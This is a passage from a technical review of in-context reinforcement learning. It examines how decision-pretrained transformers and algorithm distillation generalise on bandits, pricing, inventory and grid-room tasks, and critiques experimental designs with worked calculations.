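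Each pull of an arm triples the odds that it is the better one, since an expert would be three times as likely to pull the better arm. The poor arm has 12 more pulls, so the counts favour it by $3^{12}$, or about 530,000 to 1. The payouts favour the good arm. Each pull contributes

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.3^2} \approx 0.22 \text{ nats}$$

which over 20 pulls comes to 4.4 nats, or odds of about 85 to 1. A model without the expert assumption would therefore pick the good arm with near certainty. A model that fitted the expert data exactly would favour the poor arm by more than 6,000 to 1. More data in the same proportions would make it even more certain, because the counts supply about three times as much evidence per pull as the payouts do.

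DPT-Exp should be less extreme than this, because the expert's share varied across pretraining contexts. Suppose a long five-armed context has 65% of its pulls on a poor arm and 15% on the best one. Given how the pretraining data was generated, the odds from the pull counts alone level off below 50 to 1 in favour of the poor arm, while the evidence from the payouts keeps growing. Enough reward data should therefore outweigh the counts, although the model could still choose badly in a short context.

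Lee and colleagues did not test this case separately. When the expert's share is 0%, the most frequently pulled arm is not the best one in four-fifths of contexts. But they report the average loss over all the 0% contexts, which doesn't show how DPT-Exp behaved when counts and payouts favoured different arms. A clearer test would hold the payouts fixed, vary the number of pulls, and record the model's choice.

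The closest experiment tested language models. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) used histories of 2 to 10 random actions and checked whether the model favoured the most frequent action, the one with the highest reward or another action. A small language model tended to repeat the most frequent action even when its reward was low. Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning reduced this tendency but did not remove it. The model had no DPT-style pretraining on expert contexts, so its bias may have a different cause from any similar bias in a DPT.

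### Biased data and rising noise

*In-Context Curiosity* (Yang and Chen, 2025) tested DPTs online after pretraining on biased data. It used three-armed Gaussian bandits, again with average payouts between 0 and 1, and two pretraining datasets. In the "ideal" dataset, 20% of pulls went to the best arm by design and the rest were random, and payout variance ranged from 0.1 to 1.0. In the "tricky" dataset, 80% of pulls went to the best arm by design, payout variance was always 0.1, and the episodes were long.

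The tricky data lead an online model to treat its own guesses as evidence about which arm is best. With three arms, the best arm gets 87% of the pulls in these data and each of the others gets about 7%, so an arm is 13 times as likely to be pulled if it is the best, compared with only 1.75 times in the ideal data. An exactly fitted model starts by giving each arm a one-third chance of being the best. If it pulls arm 1, it treats the pull as if an expert had made it, and the pull alone raises the probability that arm 1 is best to 87%. A payout of 0 lowers this only to about 59%. If a second pull of arm 1 also pays 0, the probability rises to about 90%, because the second pull raises it more than the second 0 lowers it.

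Yang and Chen warn in general terms that a model trained on heavily expert data may exploit the wrong arm. To measure this danger, they ran each model on 1,000 new bandits at each of several noise levels, including variances of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. DPT's regret rose with the variance, and it rose faster than their modified model's regret. The difference between the models was small after ideal pretraining and larger after tricky pretraining.

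Part of that rise in regret would occur with any algorithm, even on familiar tasks, because telling two arms apart takes nine times as many pulls at a variance of 0.9 as at 0.1. The ideal data already covered variances up to 1.0, so these three noise levels were outside the training data only for the models trained on tricky data.

Even for those models, the cause of the trouble is unclear, because the tricky data combine a strong expert bias with a single noise level and long episodes. The basic model of Lee and colleagues also trained at a single noise level, and it coped with a variance 2.8 times as high. This is only weak evidence that the expert bias matters, because Yang and Chen raised the variance further, up to ninefold. Yang and Chen's DPT also can't have relied on counts alone, because then noise in the payouts would not have affected its choices, and its regret would have been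 as high at low variance as at high variance.

### Curiosity as a remedy

Yang and Chen's modified model, the Prediction-Powered Transformer (PPT), has a second transformer that predicts the average payout of each arm from the context. The policy receives these predictions as extra input. Its loss also includes a new term, which they call in-context curiosity:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E} \sum_j \left[ -\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid D_j, c_{1:j}) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \left(\hat\mu_j(a) - \mu_a\right)^2 \pi_\theta(a \mid D_j, c_{1:j}) \right]$$

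The first part is the ordinary DPT loss, where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $c_{1:j}$ are the predictions so far. In the second part, $\hat\mu_j(a)$ is the predicted average reward of arm $a$ and $\mu_a$ is the true average. The policy lowers its loss by putting probability on arms that the predictor gets wrong, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this second part.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 200 and the predictor is right about every arm except one of the worse ones, where it is off by 0.1. The squared error is 0.01, and multiplying it by $\lambda$ gives 2. If the label is known, the total loss is lowest when the policy splits its probability equally between the best arm and the mispredicted one. If the error were only 0.05, the term would be too small to move any probability off the best arm.

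The policy can't see the true averages at test time, so it learns from this term which contexts tend to produce large prediction errors. An ideal predictor would output each arm's posterior mean, and its expected squared error would be the posterior variance, which is usually largest for the arms with the fewest pulls. The curiosity term should therefore act much like UCB's bonus for rarely pulled arms. It also counteracts the count cue from expert data by sending the policy to arms an expert would have avoided.

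When $\lambda$ was zero, PPT behaved almost exactly like DPT. Moderate values, typically between 100 and 500, slowed the rise in regret and did little harm to performance on familiar bandits. They also made total regret more consistent from one bandit to the next, as we would expect if fewer runs got stuck on a poor arm. Very large values could destabilise training, because the policy exploited the good arms too little. PPT normally needs the true averages in pretraining, but Yang and Chen found that averages computed from each recorded episode worked about as well.

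PPT's advantage over DPT shrank as the variance rose above about 0.5, after both kinds of pretraining. PPT's regret must therefore have risen faster than DPT's over that range, so PPT degrades more slowly only under moderate noise.

Yang and Chen attribute the limits of their method to the pretraining data, arguing that curiosity can't make up for a lack of diversity. This explanation fits the tricky data, where the predictor was trained only on a variance of 0.1. At a variance of 0.9, its errors after ten pulls of an arm would be about three times as large as those the policy was trained on, so the policy would stop exploring too soon. The explanation fits the ideal data less well, since those included high variances. A simpler explanation may cover both datasets. With enough noise and a limited number of pulls, no algorithm does much better than random choice, which loses 0.25 per pull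 with three arms, so the differences between algorithms shrink.

*From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) changes the training target instead. Its model, the Q-Target Pretrained Transformer, uses the rewards and transitions in the context to estimate the value of each action rather than to predict actions. It outperformed models trained to predict behaviour when the data came from random or mediocre policies, although gaps in the data remained a problem. A DPT trained on optimal labels never had to imitate mediocre actions, so it would not benefit in quite the same way. But a value target could still help with expert-biased contexts, where a network may be able to identify the best arm from the number of pulls alone but must use the rewards to predict that arm's value.

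## Bandits in which the opposite arms pay

Laskin and colleagues tested algorithm distillation (AD) on bandits that reversed which arms usually gave rewards in training, and their model still did nearly as well as a standard bandit algorithm. Researchers often cite this as evidence that such networks run their own learning algorithm, but there are simpler explanations. Nobody seems to have tried the test on a decision-pretrained transformer (DPT).

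### The original experiment

Laskin and colleagues ran the upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB) on ten-armed bandits that lasted 100 pulls each. They then trained a transformer on the saved histories to predict UCB's next pull. The reward was under the odd arms 95% of the time in training and under the even arms 95% of the time at test. They don't explain the other 5%, but presumably one pretraining bandit in twenty already favoured the even arms.

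They compared AD with RL² and with expert distillation, which uses the same kind of network as AD but trains it only on the actions of experts, who have nothing left to learn. They put all the scores on a common scale:

$$\text{score} = \frac{r - r_{\text{random}}}{r_{\text{UCB}} - r_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward a method earned, so random pulls score 0 and UCB scores 1.

| Method | What it trains on | Odd arms usually pay | Even arms usually pay |
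|---|---|---|---|
| AD | UCB's learning histories | Learns reliably | Nearly as good as UCB |
| RL² | Total reward | Learns reliably | Fails to learn |
| Expert distillation | Expert actions | Beats random pulls, but does not learn reliably | Fails to learn |

The training signal is a likelier explanation than the type of network for why AD beat RL² at test, because replacing the recurrent network in RL² with a transformer brought no general advantage. If only 5% of training bandits favour even arms, RL² gains little reward from learning to handle those bandits. UCB, which generated AD's training histories, tries even arms in every bandit because it favours arms with little data. AD was therefore trained to predict even arms at some steps in every history, including histories where those arms paid badly.

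### A repetition with disguised arms

In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces*, Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues (2023) repeated the design and gave the exact split. Their bandits had 4 to 20 arms, which paid 0 or 1. In 95% of the pretraining bandits, each odd arm's average payout was a random number between 0.5 and 1, and each even arm's was between 0 and 0.5. In the other 5%, the ranges were swapped. The researchers ran Thompson sampling for 300 pulls on each of 10,000 bandits, so about 500 of the histories came from bandits whose even arms paid more on average.

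In the test bandits, either the even arms had the higher range of averages or every arm's average was drawn from the full range between 0 and 1. The Headless-AD model came close to Thompson sampling in both cases, tested on 100 bandits of each kind with five random seeds.

Headless-AD's design makes this result hard to interpret. An ordinary AD network has one output for each arm. Headless-AD instead gives every arm a new random vector at each training step, outputs a vector, and favours the arms whose vectors are most similar to that output. Because each arm's vector keeps changing, the network can't easily learn that odd arms tend to pay. It could still learn this, because the input begins with a list of all the arms' vectors, and the sample code lists the arms in a fixed order. But if it never did, reversing the pattern would make no difference. Sinii and colleagues compared Headless-AD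 with Thompson sampling and random pulls in this test, but not with ordinary AD.

They also tested Headless-AD on bandits with up to 50 arms, and it matched Thompson sampling even though no pretraining bandit had more than 20. The random vectors probably explain this too, since arm 50 is represented by the same kind of random vector as arm 5.

They also trained the network with a different loss. That version tried only 2.4 arms on average and its regret grew linearly, which means it wasn't learning. It still scored 0.63 on a scale where random pulls score 0 and Thompson sampling scores 1. A normalised score well above zero is therefore weak evidence of learning unless the regret curve also flattens.

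Sinii and colleagues left DPTs to future work, and no later paper appears to have tested them on bandits in which the opposite arms pay. Lee and colleagues and Yang and Chen did not vary which arms tended to pay, and neither did *Random Policy Enables In-Context Reinforcement Learning within Trust Horizons* (2024), which only switched from Gaussian to 0-or-1 payouts. So all the evidence from opposite-arm bandits comes from models that imitate a learning algorithm.

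### Is reinforcement learning the only explanation?

Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) argue in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* that memorised pretraining tasks can't explain why a model improves on a task as different from them as the bandit of Laskin and colleagues. They write that the "only plausible explanation" seems to be a reinforcement learning process in the forward pass, the computation that turns a network's input into its output while the weights stay fixed.

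But if 5% of pretraining bandits favoured even arms, the test bandits weren't a new kind of task. Ordinary Bayesian updating would recover quickly, as in the three-armed bandit with a prior of 1%. In the bandits of Sinii and colleagues, the odds of even arms being favoured start at 1 to 19 and triple each time the first pull of an odd arm fails or the first pull of an even arm pays. A system that tried a new arm each time would need only about six pulls, on average, to conclude that even arms were more likely to be the favoured ones.

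The two explanations also overlap. Moeini and colleagues, who include everyone who wrote *Towards Provable Emergence*, define reinforcement learning algorithms broadly, as learning algorithms for sequential decision problems. Thompson sampling fits that definition, and it consists of Bayesian updating followed by a choice of action. The remaining dispute is whether the network's procedure works only for the kinds of task in pretraining or for others too.

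For AD, there is an even simpler explanation. UCB picks its next arm from the history alone. Suppose an AD network fits its training data exactly and sees the whole history $h$. Its probability for arm $a$ is an average over the pretraining tasks $\tau$, weighted by how probable each one is given the history:

$$\sum_\tau P(\tau \mid h)\, P_{\text{UCB}}(a \mid h) = P_{\text{UCB}}(a \mid h)$$

The weights sum to one and drop out, so the network behaves like UCB whatever the prior was. But an exactly fitted DPT assigns each arm the probability that it is the best one, which depends on the prior. A DPT trained mostly on odd-arm bandits should therefore begin with odd arms. An exact copy of UCB would have no such preference to overcome, so the test of Laskin and colleagues is easier for AD than it would be for a DPT.

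Chen and colleagues describe AD in similar terms, as "Bayesian imitation" of the source algorithm. Wang and colleagues find it unsurprising that a network trained to imitate a reinforcement learning algorithm behaves like one. This undercuts their use of the bandit, since the network in that experiment was trained this way.

A real AD network fits its data only approximately, so the 5% may still have helped by supplying examples. Suppose each arm of a ten-armed bandit with the payout ranges of Sinii and colleagues has been pulled once, and every even arm paid and every odd arm failed. This happens about once in a million under the usual pattern and about once in 18 under the opposite one. Without any opposite bandits, a dataset of 10,000 histories would almost certainly contain no such case, and the network would have to generalise from less extreme ones.

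RL² presumably trained on the same mixture of bandits and still failed at test. So the 5% was not enough to make every training method work, even though an ideal Bayesian learner would have recovered.

### Removing the opposite bandits

Removing the opposite bandits from pretraining would show whether a model's success depends on them. The experimenter would have to leave out every bandit in which an even arm is best, whatever its overall pattern, because otherwise a posterior sampler might choose the right arm after sampling the wrong task.

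The removal would make an exact posterior sampler do worse than random pulls. With ten arms and the payout ranges above, the best even arm at test averages about 0.92 and the best odd arm about 0.42. The sampler would pull only odd arms, because no even arm was ever best in pretraining, so it would fall short of the best arm by at least 0.5 per pull on average. Random pulls would fall short by only about 0.42, so the sampler would score below zero on the scale of Laskin and colleagues. A network that had learned a general procedure for finding good arms would still find the best even arm.

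| Model | 5% of pretraining bandits favour even arms | None do |
|---|---|---|
| DPT that matches posterior sampling exactly | Switches to even arms | Pulls only odd arms |
| DPT with a general learning procedure | Switches to even arms | Switches to even arms |
| AD that copies UCB exactly | Switches to even arms | Switches to even arms |

The existing experiments correspond to the middle column, where all three models succeed. Lowering the share gradually would not be enough to distinguish the two DPTs, because even at 0.1%, the Bayesian calculation above gives about 14 pulls instead of six, a small delay in a run of 300.

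If a DPT switched to even arms after the removal, it could not be an exact posterior sampler, and the explanation based on a small prior would fail for that model. If it kept to odd arms, the cause might be Bayesian updating or a fixed habit. An experimenter could tell which by checking whether the model moved between odd arms in response to their payouts. An AD model that succeeded would have generalised well from its source algorithm, but this would not show that a DPT, which has no algorithm to copy, could develop one.

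Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) point out in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* that performance alone, such as total reward, does not reveal which algorithm a network has learned. They search for histories on which the candidate algorithms disagree, fix that set before examining the network, and then compare action probabilities using the total variation distance averaged over the set. If the candidates are more than $2\epsilon$ apart by this measure and the network is within $\epsilon$ of one of them, that candidate is the closest match.

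After the removal, a suitable history might contain 20 pulls of each arm, with the even arms paying three quarters of the time and the odd arms one quarter. UCB would choose an even arm and the posterior sampler an odd one, so the distance between them is 1, the maximum. A network within 0.5 of either would have a clear closest match. As Wu and colleagues note, this comparison identifies the best description among the candidates but doesn't reveal the computation inside the network.

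### A theorem about predicting values

Wang and colleagues ask why ordinary reinforcement learning, with no algorithm to imitate, can produce a network that learns from its context. They study this question in a simpler problem, policy evaluation, and do not try to prove their claim about the bandit. In policy evaluation, the network predicts the value of a state rather than choosing actions. The value is the total future reward from that state under a fixed policy, with rewards $t$ steps away multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ below 1.

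Their first theorem concerns a particular setting of the weights that earlier work had found in trained networks. The input lists every state, its reward and the exact probabilities of moving to each other state. With these weights, each layer performs one step of temporal difference learning, a standard method that corrects a state's estimated value using the reward and the estimated value of the next state. For this input, the step simplifies to

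$$w_{l+1} = r + \gamma P w_l$$

where $w_l$ contains the value estimates after $l$ layers, $r$ the rewards and $P$ the transition probabilities. Suppose a process has a single state that pays 1 at every step and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The true value is 10. The estimate starts at 0, then becomes 1, 1.9 and 2.71, and reaches about 9.6 after 30 layers. The theorem shows that the estimates converge to the true values as the number of layers grows to infinity.

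The second theorem explains why training might produce these weights. It shows that, in pretraining by temporal difference learning, the average update at these weights shrinks to zero as the network gets deeper. The prediction error falls in proportion to $\gamma^L$ for $L$ layers, while the gradient that multiplies it grows no faster than about $L^2$. A corollary gives the same result for training on complete observed returns. The size of the update can't be negative, so these weights minimise it in the limit. Other weights may do so too, and the theorem does not show that training will reach any of them.

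The proofs also assume linear attention (a simplified transformer layer), the same weights in every layer and many weights fixed at zero. Wang and colleagues also did 20 training runs for each method, using 30 layers and 20,000 tasks per run. The trained weights closely matched the predicted ones. The models' predictions improved as the context grew, even though the test contexts were sampled trajectories instead of complete descriptions. But the test tasks came from the training distribution.

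The first theorem gives some support to the idea of a general procedure. It holds for any rewards and transition probabilities, including those that never occur in pretraining, so a network with these weights would not depend on a prior over tasks. But in the theorem, the network's input already contains everything needed to calculate the answer. In the opposite-arm bandit, the model must decide which arms to try and infer the payouts from noisy pulls, and a prior matters because the pulls give incomplete information. The theorem shows that weights favoured by training can implement a procedure that works outside the pretraining distribution, but not that the network of Laskin and colleagues, or any DPT, has learned one.

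## Bandit, pricing and inventory models in longer runs and shifted environments

Even on tasks from its pretraining distribution, a DPT encounters unfamiliar histories, because another policy chose the actions in its pretraining contexts. *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making*, by Wang, Pan and colleagues, examines this mismatch. It also reports tests with different noise and longer runs. The models had lower regret than standard algorithms throughout, but most of the tests differed from pretraining less than their descriptions suggest.

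The experiments used ordinary bandits and three problems in which the action is a number or a point in space. In a linear bandit, the reward is a weighted sum of the action's coordinates, with unknown weights. In dynamic pricing, a seller sets a price, observes the demand and earns price times demand. In the newsvendor problem, a seller orders stock before knowing the demand, then pays for every unit left over and every sale missed. An action in these problems affects the reward but not later rounds.

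### Training on another policy's histories

Lin and colleagues measure the mismatch with a distribution ratio. It compares the policy that an exactly fitted network would follow, $P_E$, with the policy that collected the pretraining histories, $P_0$. In a bandit, over $T$ rounds,

$$\mathcal{R} = \mathbb{E}_{P_E}\left[\prod_{s=1}^{T} \frac{P_E(a_s \mid D_{s-1})}{P_0(a_s \mid D_{s-1})}\right]$$

For a DPT, $P_E$ is Thompson sampling. If the pretraining histories contain random pulls of five arms, $P_0$ is always 1/5, and once Thompson sampling has nearly settled on one arm, each further round multiplies the ratio by up to 5. Ten such rounds multiply it by up to about 10 million. The regret bound contains the factor $\sqrt{\mathcal{R}/n}$, where $n$ is the number of pretraining histories. The amount of data needed to keep the bound the same therefore grows in proportion to $\mathcal{R}$, which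 in the worst case means exponentially with the length of the run. Algorithm distillation avoids this growth because the same algorithm supplies the histories and the labels, so the ratio is 1.

If a share $\alpha$ of the histories come from Thompson sampling, the ratio $\mathcal{R}$ can't exceed $1/\alpha$, so even 10% limits it to 10. Lin and colleagues tried shares of 0%, 10%, 50% and 100% on five-armed bandits and filled the rest with random pulls. Regret was worse when the ratio was higher, as the theory predicts. But the model trained only on random pulls still imitated Thompson sampling for about the first 30 rounds, even though the bound would have been useless by then.

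Lee and colleagues' basic DPT matched Thompson sampling for 500 rounds without pretraining on any Thompson sampling histories. The difference may come from their pretraining contexts, some of which resemble the late stage of a Thompson sampling run, when one arm gets nearly all the pulls. Uniformly random pulls almost never produce such a context.

### Mixing in the model's own histories

Wang and colleagues train the transformer partly on histories that it generates itself. For the first 50 of 130 training iterations, they take all the histories from a fixed collecting policy. After that, they generate two thirds with the current version of the transformer. They keep one third from the collecting policy because generating histories with the transformer takes longer. The labels are optimal actions throughout.

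This lowered test regret in pricing, linear bandits and the newsvendor problem. It also worked on a 20-armed bandit with Lee and colleagues' DPT architecture. In a separate bandit test, performance was similar when 10%, 33% or 66% of the histories came from the collecting policy, but worse at 90%.

Training a model on its own output could make it unstable, because each update changes the data for the next. Wang and colleagues argue that this won't happen if the network is flexible enough. They reason that the best prediction for a given history is the same whichever policy produced it, so every mixture of histories has the same ideal solution.

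That argument depends on the posterior-sampling theorem's compliance condition, under which a collecting policy may use only what the history has revealed. The paper's own collecting policy violates this condition. Once $t$ exceeds 4, it plays the optimal action in round $t$ with probability $1 - 2/\sqrt{t}$, and otherwise it adds random noise to the optimal action. In the 20-armed bandit, it therefore pulls the best arm about 64 times in 100 rounds, and all its other pulls are of arms numbered within two of the best one. A network could learn to find the best arm from the numbers of the arms pulled, without using the rewards.

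The transformer doesn't know the best arm in advance, so its histories contain no such clue. Mixing them into the training data may help partly because they make the clue less reliable, not only because they resemble the test histories. Wang and colleagues got similar final performance when they collected data with UCB, which is compliant, but they used mixing in that experiment too. To separate the two explanations, they would need to train on UCB histories with and without mixing.

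### Why the best prediction may not explore

A network can fit its training data perfectly and still fail to explore, depending on the loss. For ordinary bandits, Wang and colleagues used cross-entropy loss, which teaches a network the probability that each action is optimal. For prices they used squared error, which is minimised by predicting the average optimal price across the possible markets, weighted by each market's probability.

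Their Proposition 4.3 shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a seller faces one of two equally likely markets:

- In market A, average demand is 2 minus the price, so the best price is 1.
- In market B, average demand is 0.8 minus a fifth of the price, so the best price is 2.

The average of the two best prices is 1.5. At that price, average demand is 0.5 in both markets, so the model can't tell from sales which market it is in. The two markets stay equally likely, and the model charges 1.5 forever. It loses 0.25 per round in market A and 0.05 in market B, so its regret grows linearly. The paper constructs a similar example for linear bandits.

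This failure doesn't match any of the three outcomes described at the start. The model doesn't learn from its rewards or act erratically. It also doesn't fall back on behaviour that suited a pretraining task, because 1.5 isn't the best price in either market. An observer might conclude that the model has a settled preference for middling prices, but the loss function causes this behaviour. The failure also occurs without a shift in tasks, since both markets were in pretraining.

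Sampling avoids the trap. If the seller can charge only 1 or 2, a network trained with cross-entropy gives each price a probability of one half, and sampling picks one of them. At a price of 1, average demand is 1 in market A and 0.6 in market B, so the sales are informative. A price of 2 is equally informative. The table compares the two approaches in market A, with noise of standard deviation 1, as in the proposition:

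| Rounds | Regret when always charging 1.5 | Approximate regret of posterior sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 7 |
| 50 | 12.5 | 13 |
| 100 | 25 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 18 |

Posterior sampling does worse at first because it sometimes charges 2 and sells almost nothing. By round 50 it has nearly caught up, and it loses little after that. In a 20-round run, the model that never explores would look better.

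However, with sampling, the model only tries actions that are optimal in some task that still has nonzero probability under its posterior, which is why the posterior sampler in the earlier three-armed bandit never tried arm 3.

Wang and colleagues report that they never saw linear regret of this kind in their experiments. Their explanation, Proposition 4.4, is that a trained transformer differs slightly from the ideal predictor, and these errors act as exploration. With $k$ possible environments,

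$$\text{Regret} \le O\left(\Delta_{\text{exploit}}\, T + \frac{\log k}{\Delta_{\text{explore}}}\right)$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{exploit}}$ is the maximum reward lost per round because of the errors, and $\Delta_{\text{explore}}$ is the minimum evidence per round that the model's actions provide against any false environment.

The second quantity assumes much of what needs explaining, because a positive $\Delta_{\text{explore}}$ means that the model explores enough after every possible history. The first term also still grows linearly with $T$ unless the errors lose no reward on average. In Wang and colleagues' worked example, the errors cancel out because the reward is linear, but they are also about as large as the action range. Smaller errors would provide much less evidence. If the seller's price strays from 1.5 by about 0.1, each round provides only about 0.003 nats, so 100 rounds would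 barely change the odds. Wang and colleagues call this a largely simplified model.

A simpler explanation may be that their pricing task prevents the trap. Each round has six market features, which might describe the season or the customers, and they change at random. The best price changes with them, so the model has to charge different prices even if it never tries to explore. If two markets look the same at one price under one set of features, they will usually look different at that price under another set.

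### What the pricing and inventory tests changed

In the main comparison, Wang and colleagues ran each model 100 times for 100 rounds. The transformer had lower average regret than every benchmark algorithm in all four problems. They attribute this partly to its knowledge of the pretraining distribution, which the benchmarks lack, and partly to its greedier choices, which favour actions that look good now over those that would provide information.

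The benchmark algorithms explore a lot for runs of only 100 rounds. For example, the version of Thompson sampling used for linear bandits samples with about 15 times the variance of an ordinary posterior. The extra exploration helps with worst-case guarantees in long runs but lowers reward over 100 rounds, so the transformer's advantage at round 100 may not last.

They then made four changes to the setting:

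| Test | In pretraining | At test | New to the transformer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand type | Linear and squared, half each | Both, only linear or only squared | No |
| Number of environments | A pool of 4, 16 or 100 | The same pool | No |
| Noise variance, in pricing | 0.2 | 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 | Yes, at 0.1 and 0.3 |
| Length, in the newsvendor problem | 100 rounds | 200 rounds | Yes |

The transformer had lower regret than the benchmarks in every one of these tests.

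Wang and colleagues use the first test to present the transformer as a solution to model misspecification, which occurs when an algorithm assumes the wrong kind of environment. The benchmarks assume that demand is linear in the market features, which squared demand violates. But half of the transformer's pretraining environments had squared demand. Even when every test environment was of one type, that type was only twice as common as in pretraining. The result shows the benefit of wide pretraining, but provides little evidence of how a transformer performs on a kind of demand it has never seen.

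Training a model on linear demand alone and testing it on squared demand would be a much harder test. With average features and coefficients, the best price is about 0.9 under linear demand and about 6.8 under squared demand. A model that had learned to charge around 0.9 would have to raise its prices more than sevenfold in response to sales figures unlike any in its training. If it kept charging about 0.9 while demand stayed far above its usual level, that would be good evidence that it was relying on its prior.

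Drawing environments from a pool makes the problem easier for a model trained on that pool. With four possible 20-armed bandits, a pull or two will often identify the right one. UCB doesn't use information about the pool and has to try every arm, which takes a fifth of the run and adds about 37 to its regret when the arms' averages come from a standard normal distribution. An ideal Bayesian algorithm that was given the pool also beat the benchmarks by a wide margin, so much of the transformer's advantage here comes from information about the possible environments. As the pools grew, the transformer's actions differed more from the ideal algorithm's.

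Wang and colleagues also varied the number of market features in pricing from 4 to 20. The transformer's advantage over the best benchmark grew with the number of features, and larger transformers did better at every number of features. These environments again came from the pretraining distribution, so the added features made the tasks harder but not novel.

Only the noise test used environments that pretraining excluded. Regret was higher at a variance of 0.3, but the benchmarks' results varied similarly, as we would expect when noise makes demand harder to estimate. The change in noise was small, raising the standard deviation from 0.45 to 0.55, while average demand at the best price is around 3.75. It also didn't change which action was best, and the same was true of Lee and colleagues' noisier bandits, which were a more demanding test.

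Lin and colleagues are less optimistic, and mention that in early experiments their transformers did not generalise well to shifted reward distributions or to longer runs. They give no figures, so it isn't clear how large the shifts were or how badly the models did.

### Runs longer than pretraining

A model can fail in a long run because its input becomes longer than any in training, or because it explored too little at the start. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) makes a similar distinction for language models that reason in text. If training rewards only answers that finish within a certain length, the model learns to stop near that length. If it continues anyway, it works from inputs it never saw in training.

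A model trained to maximise total reward over 100 rounds, such as RL², has little reason to explore in round 95, because only five rounds remain in which to use what it learns. A DPT has no direct counterpart to this incentive to stop exploring, because its training label is the optimal action however many rounds remain. When a DPT explores too little, the cause is more likely to be its loss or its prior, as in the example with two markets.

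The two failures should look different. A model that can't handle long inputs may do well up to its training length and then get worse. A model that explored too little settles on a poor action early and keeps losing about the same amount per round, with no change at the training length.

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a clear example of the first pattern. Its experiment used SafeDarkRoom, a version of Dark Room that also records a safety cost, with episodes of up to 30 steps. The experiment compared a model trained on contexts of 300 steps, or about 10 episodes, with one trained on contexts of 1,500 steps, or about 50 episodes. At test time, both models received the last 1,500 steps as context.

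| Training context | Return, episode 10 | Return, episode 50 | Cost, episode 10 | Cost, episode 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 steps | 0.834 | 0.532 | 1.148 | 4.664 |
| 1,500 steps | 0.751 | 0.980 | 2.384 | 0.617 |

The model with the shorter training context was ahead at episode 10, but by episode 50 its return had fallen by more than a third and its cost had quadrupled. The length of its input may explain the decline, since the input had grown to as much as five times the training length. Too little exploration doesn't easily explain it, because the model had already been doing well in the same room. An experimenter could test whether length is the likely cause by showing the model only the last 300 steps and checking whether its return recovers.

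Wang and colleagues used a limit of this kind when they tested longer runs, showing their transformer at most a fixed number of the most recent rounds in both pretraining and testing. They trained it on newsvendor runs of 100 rounds and tested it on runs of 200. Its orders stayed close to optimal after round 100, and its total regret was lower than the benchmarks'.

This is a useful engineering result, but the test was unlikely to reveal either kind of failure. If the window is no longer than the pretraining runs, the model never receives an input of unfamiliar length. Exploration also seems to matter little in this task. Wang and colleagues describe demand as censored, meaning that sellers who run out of stock can't see how much more they would have sold. But in their formal definition, sellers observe the full demand however much they order, so every order is equally informative and a greedy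 model loses nothing by not exploring.

A window would be riskier in a bandit, because pulling one arm reveals nothing about the others. Suppose a model has found the best of 20 arms and pulled it for so long that the window contains no other pulls. If the arms' average payouts are drawn from a standard normal distribution, the best arm averages about 1.87. A posterior sampler that used only the payouts in the window would calculate a 45% chance that one of the other 19 arms was better, so it would try another arm 45% of the time, repeating exploration it had already done. A trained network might avoid this by treating the long series of pulls as a sign that the arm is good, but the same cue can mislead a model trained on expert data.

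*Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) describes a transformer that receives a window of recent steps and outputs updated parameters for a policy, which then generates the next window. These parameters preserve what the model learned from steps that have since left the window. On 100 unfamiliar Markov decision processes, the transformer's results stayed close to those of the algorithm it was trained to imitate, even over long runs. A DPT carries no such parameters forward, so it loses any evidence that leaves its window unless its later actions happen to reflect that evidence.

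## Grid rooms with unseen goals and rearranged actions

In Dark Room, Lee and colleagues put the reward on squares that never held it in pretraining, and their DPT walked to those squares and stayed there. A posterior sampler limited to the pretraining goals would not do this. But the new squares lay among familiar ones, so the test was easier than it sounds. Nobody seems to have tested a DPT on goals far outside the trained region or with competing rewards.

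### Twenty unseen goals

At test time, the agent starts in a corner of the 10 × 10 room. The goal is nine steps away on average, so the best possible return averages about 92. In the offline test, the model received contexts from a random policy, with an average total reward of 1.1. This is roughly what chance predicts, since 100 steps spread over 100 squares land on each square about once on average. With these contexts, the model earned an average of 61.5 on the 20 held-out goals. With contexts from an expert, the model's return was nearly optimal.

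The gap between 61.5 and 92 probably exists because some contexts didn't show the goal. Lee and colleagues observed that the model took a direct path whenever the context contained a step onto the goal. Otherwise, the model could only rule out the squares in the context. It couldn't search the rest effectively because an offline context never changes, so the model's input wouldn't show that it had stepped on the goal. A model that earned 92 when the context showed the goal and 0 otherwise would average 61.5 if about two thirds of the contexts showed it. A hundred squares drawn independently would include the goal 63% of the time, although a continuous random walk would find it less often because it revisits squares.

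AD also did well with expert contexts, but did worse than DPT with random ones. Lee and colleagues explain that AD learns to infer a better policy than the one in its context, but not necessarily the best one.

Online, DPT solved each task faster on average than AD and reached a higher final return than RL². The comparison with RL² is hard to interpret, because RL² was trained to adapt within four episodes and was scored at the end of the fourth, while DPT had 40. The researchers also ran PPO, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that starts from scratch on each goal. It made no significant progress in 40 episodes, but it normally needs 100,000 steps to learn this task, 25 times as many as those episodes contain.

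All three pretrained methods did about as well on held-out goals as on training goals. One of them was RL², which failed completely when Laskin and colleagues reversed the odd and even arms of a bandit, so the held-out goals are probably only a mild change from the training tasks.

The main text reserves the held-out goals for evaluation, but the appendix describes the 20,000 datasets from those goals as validation data, which researchers normally use to monitor training and choose between versions of a model. If Lee and colleagues chose the final model this way, its scores on those goals would be slightly too high. The paper doesn't say that they did, and the choice may not have mattered much, since returns hardly varied with the size of the network, although they did fall when only 10,000 pretraining examples were used.

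### Staying on a square that was never a goal

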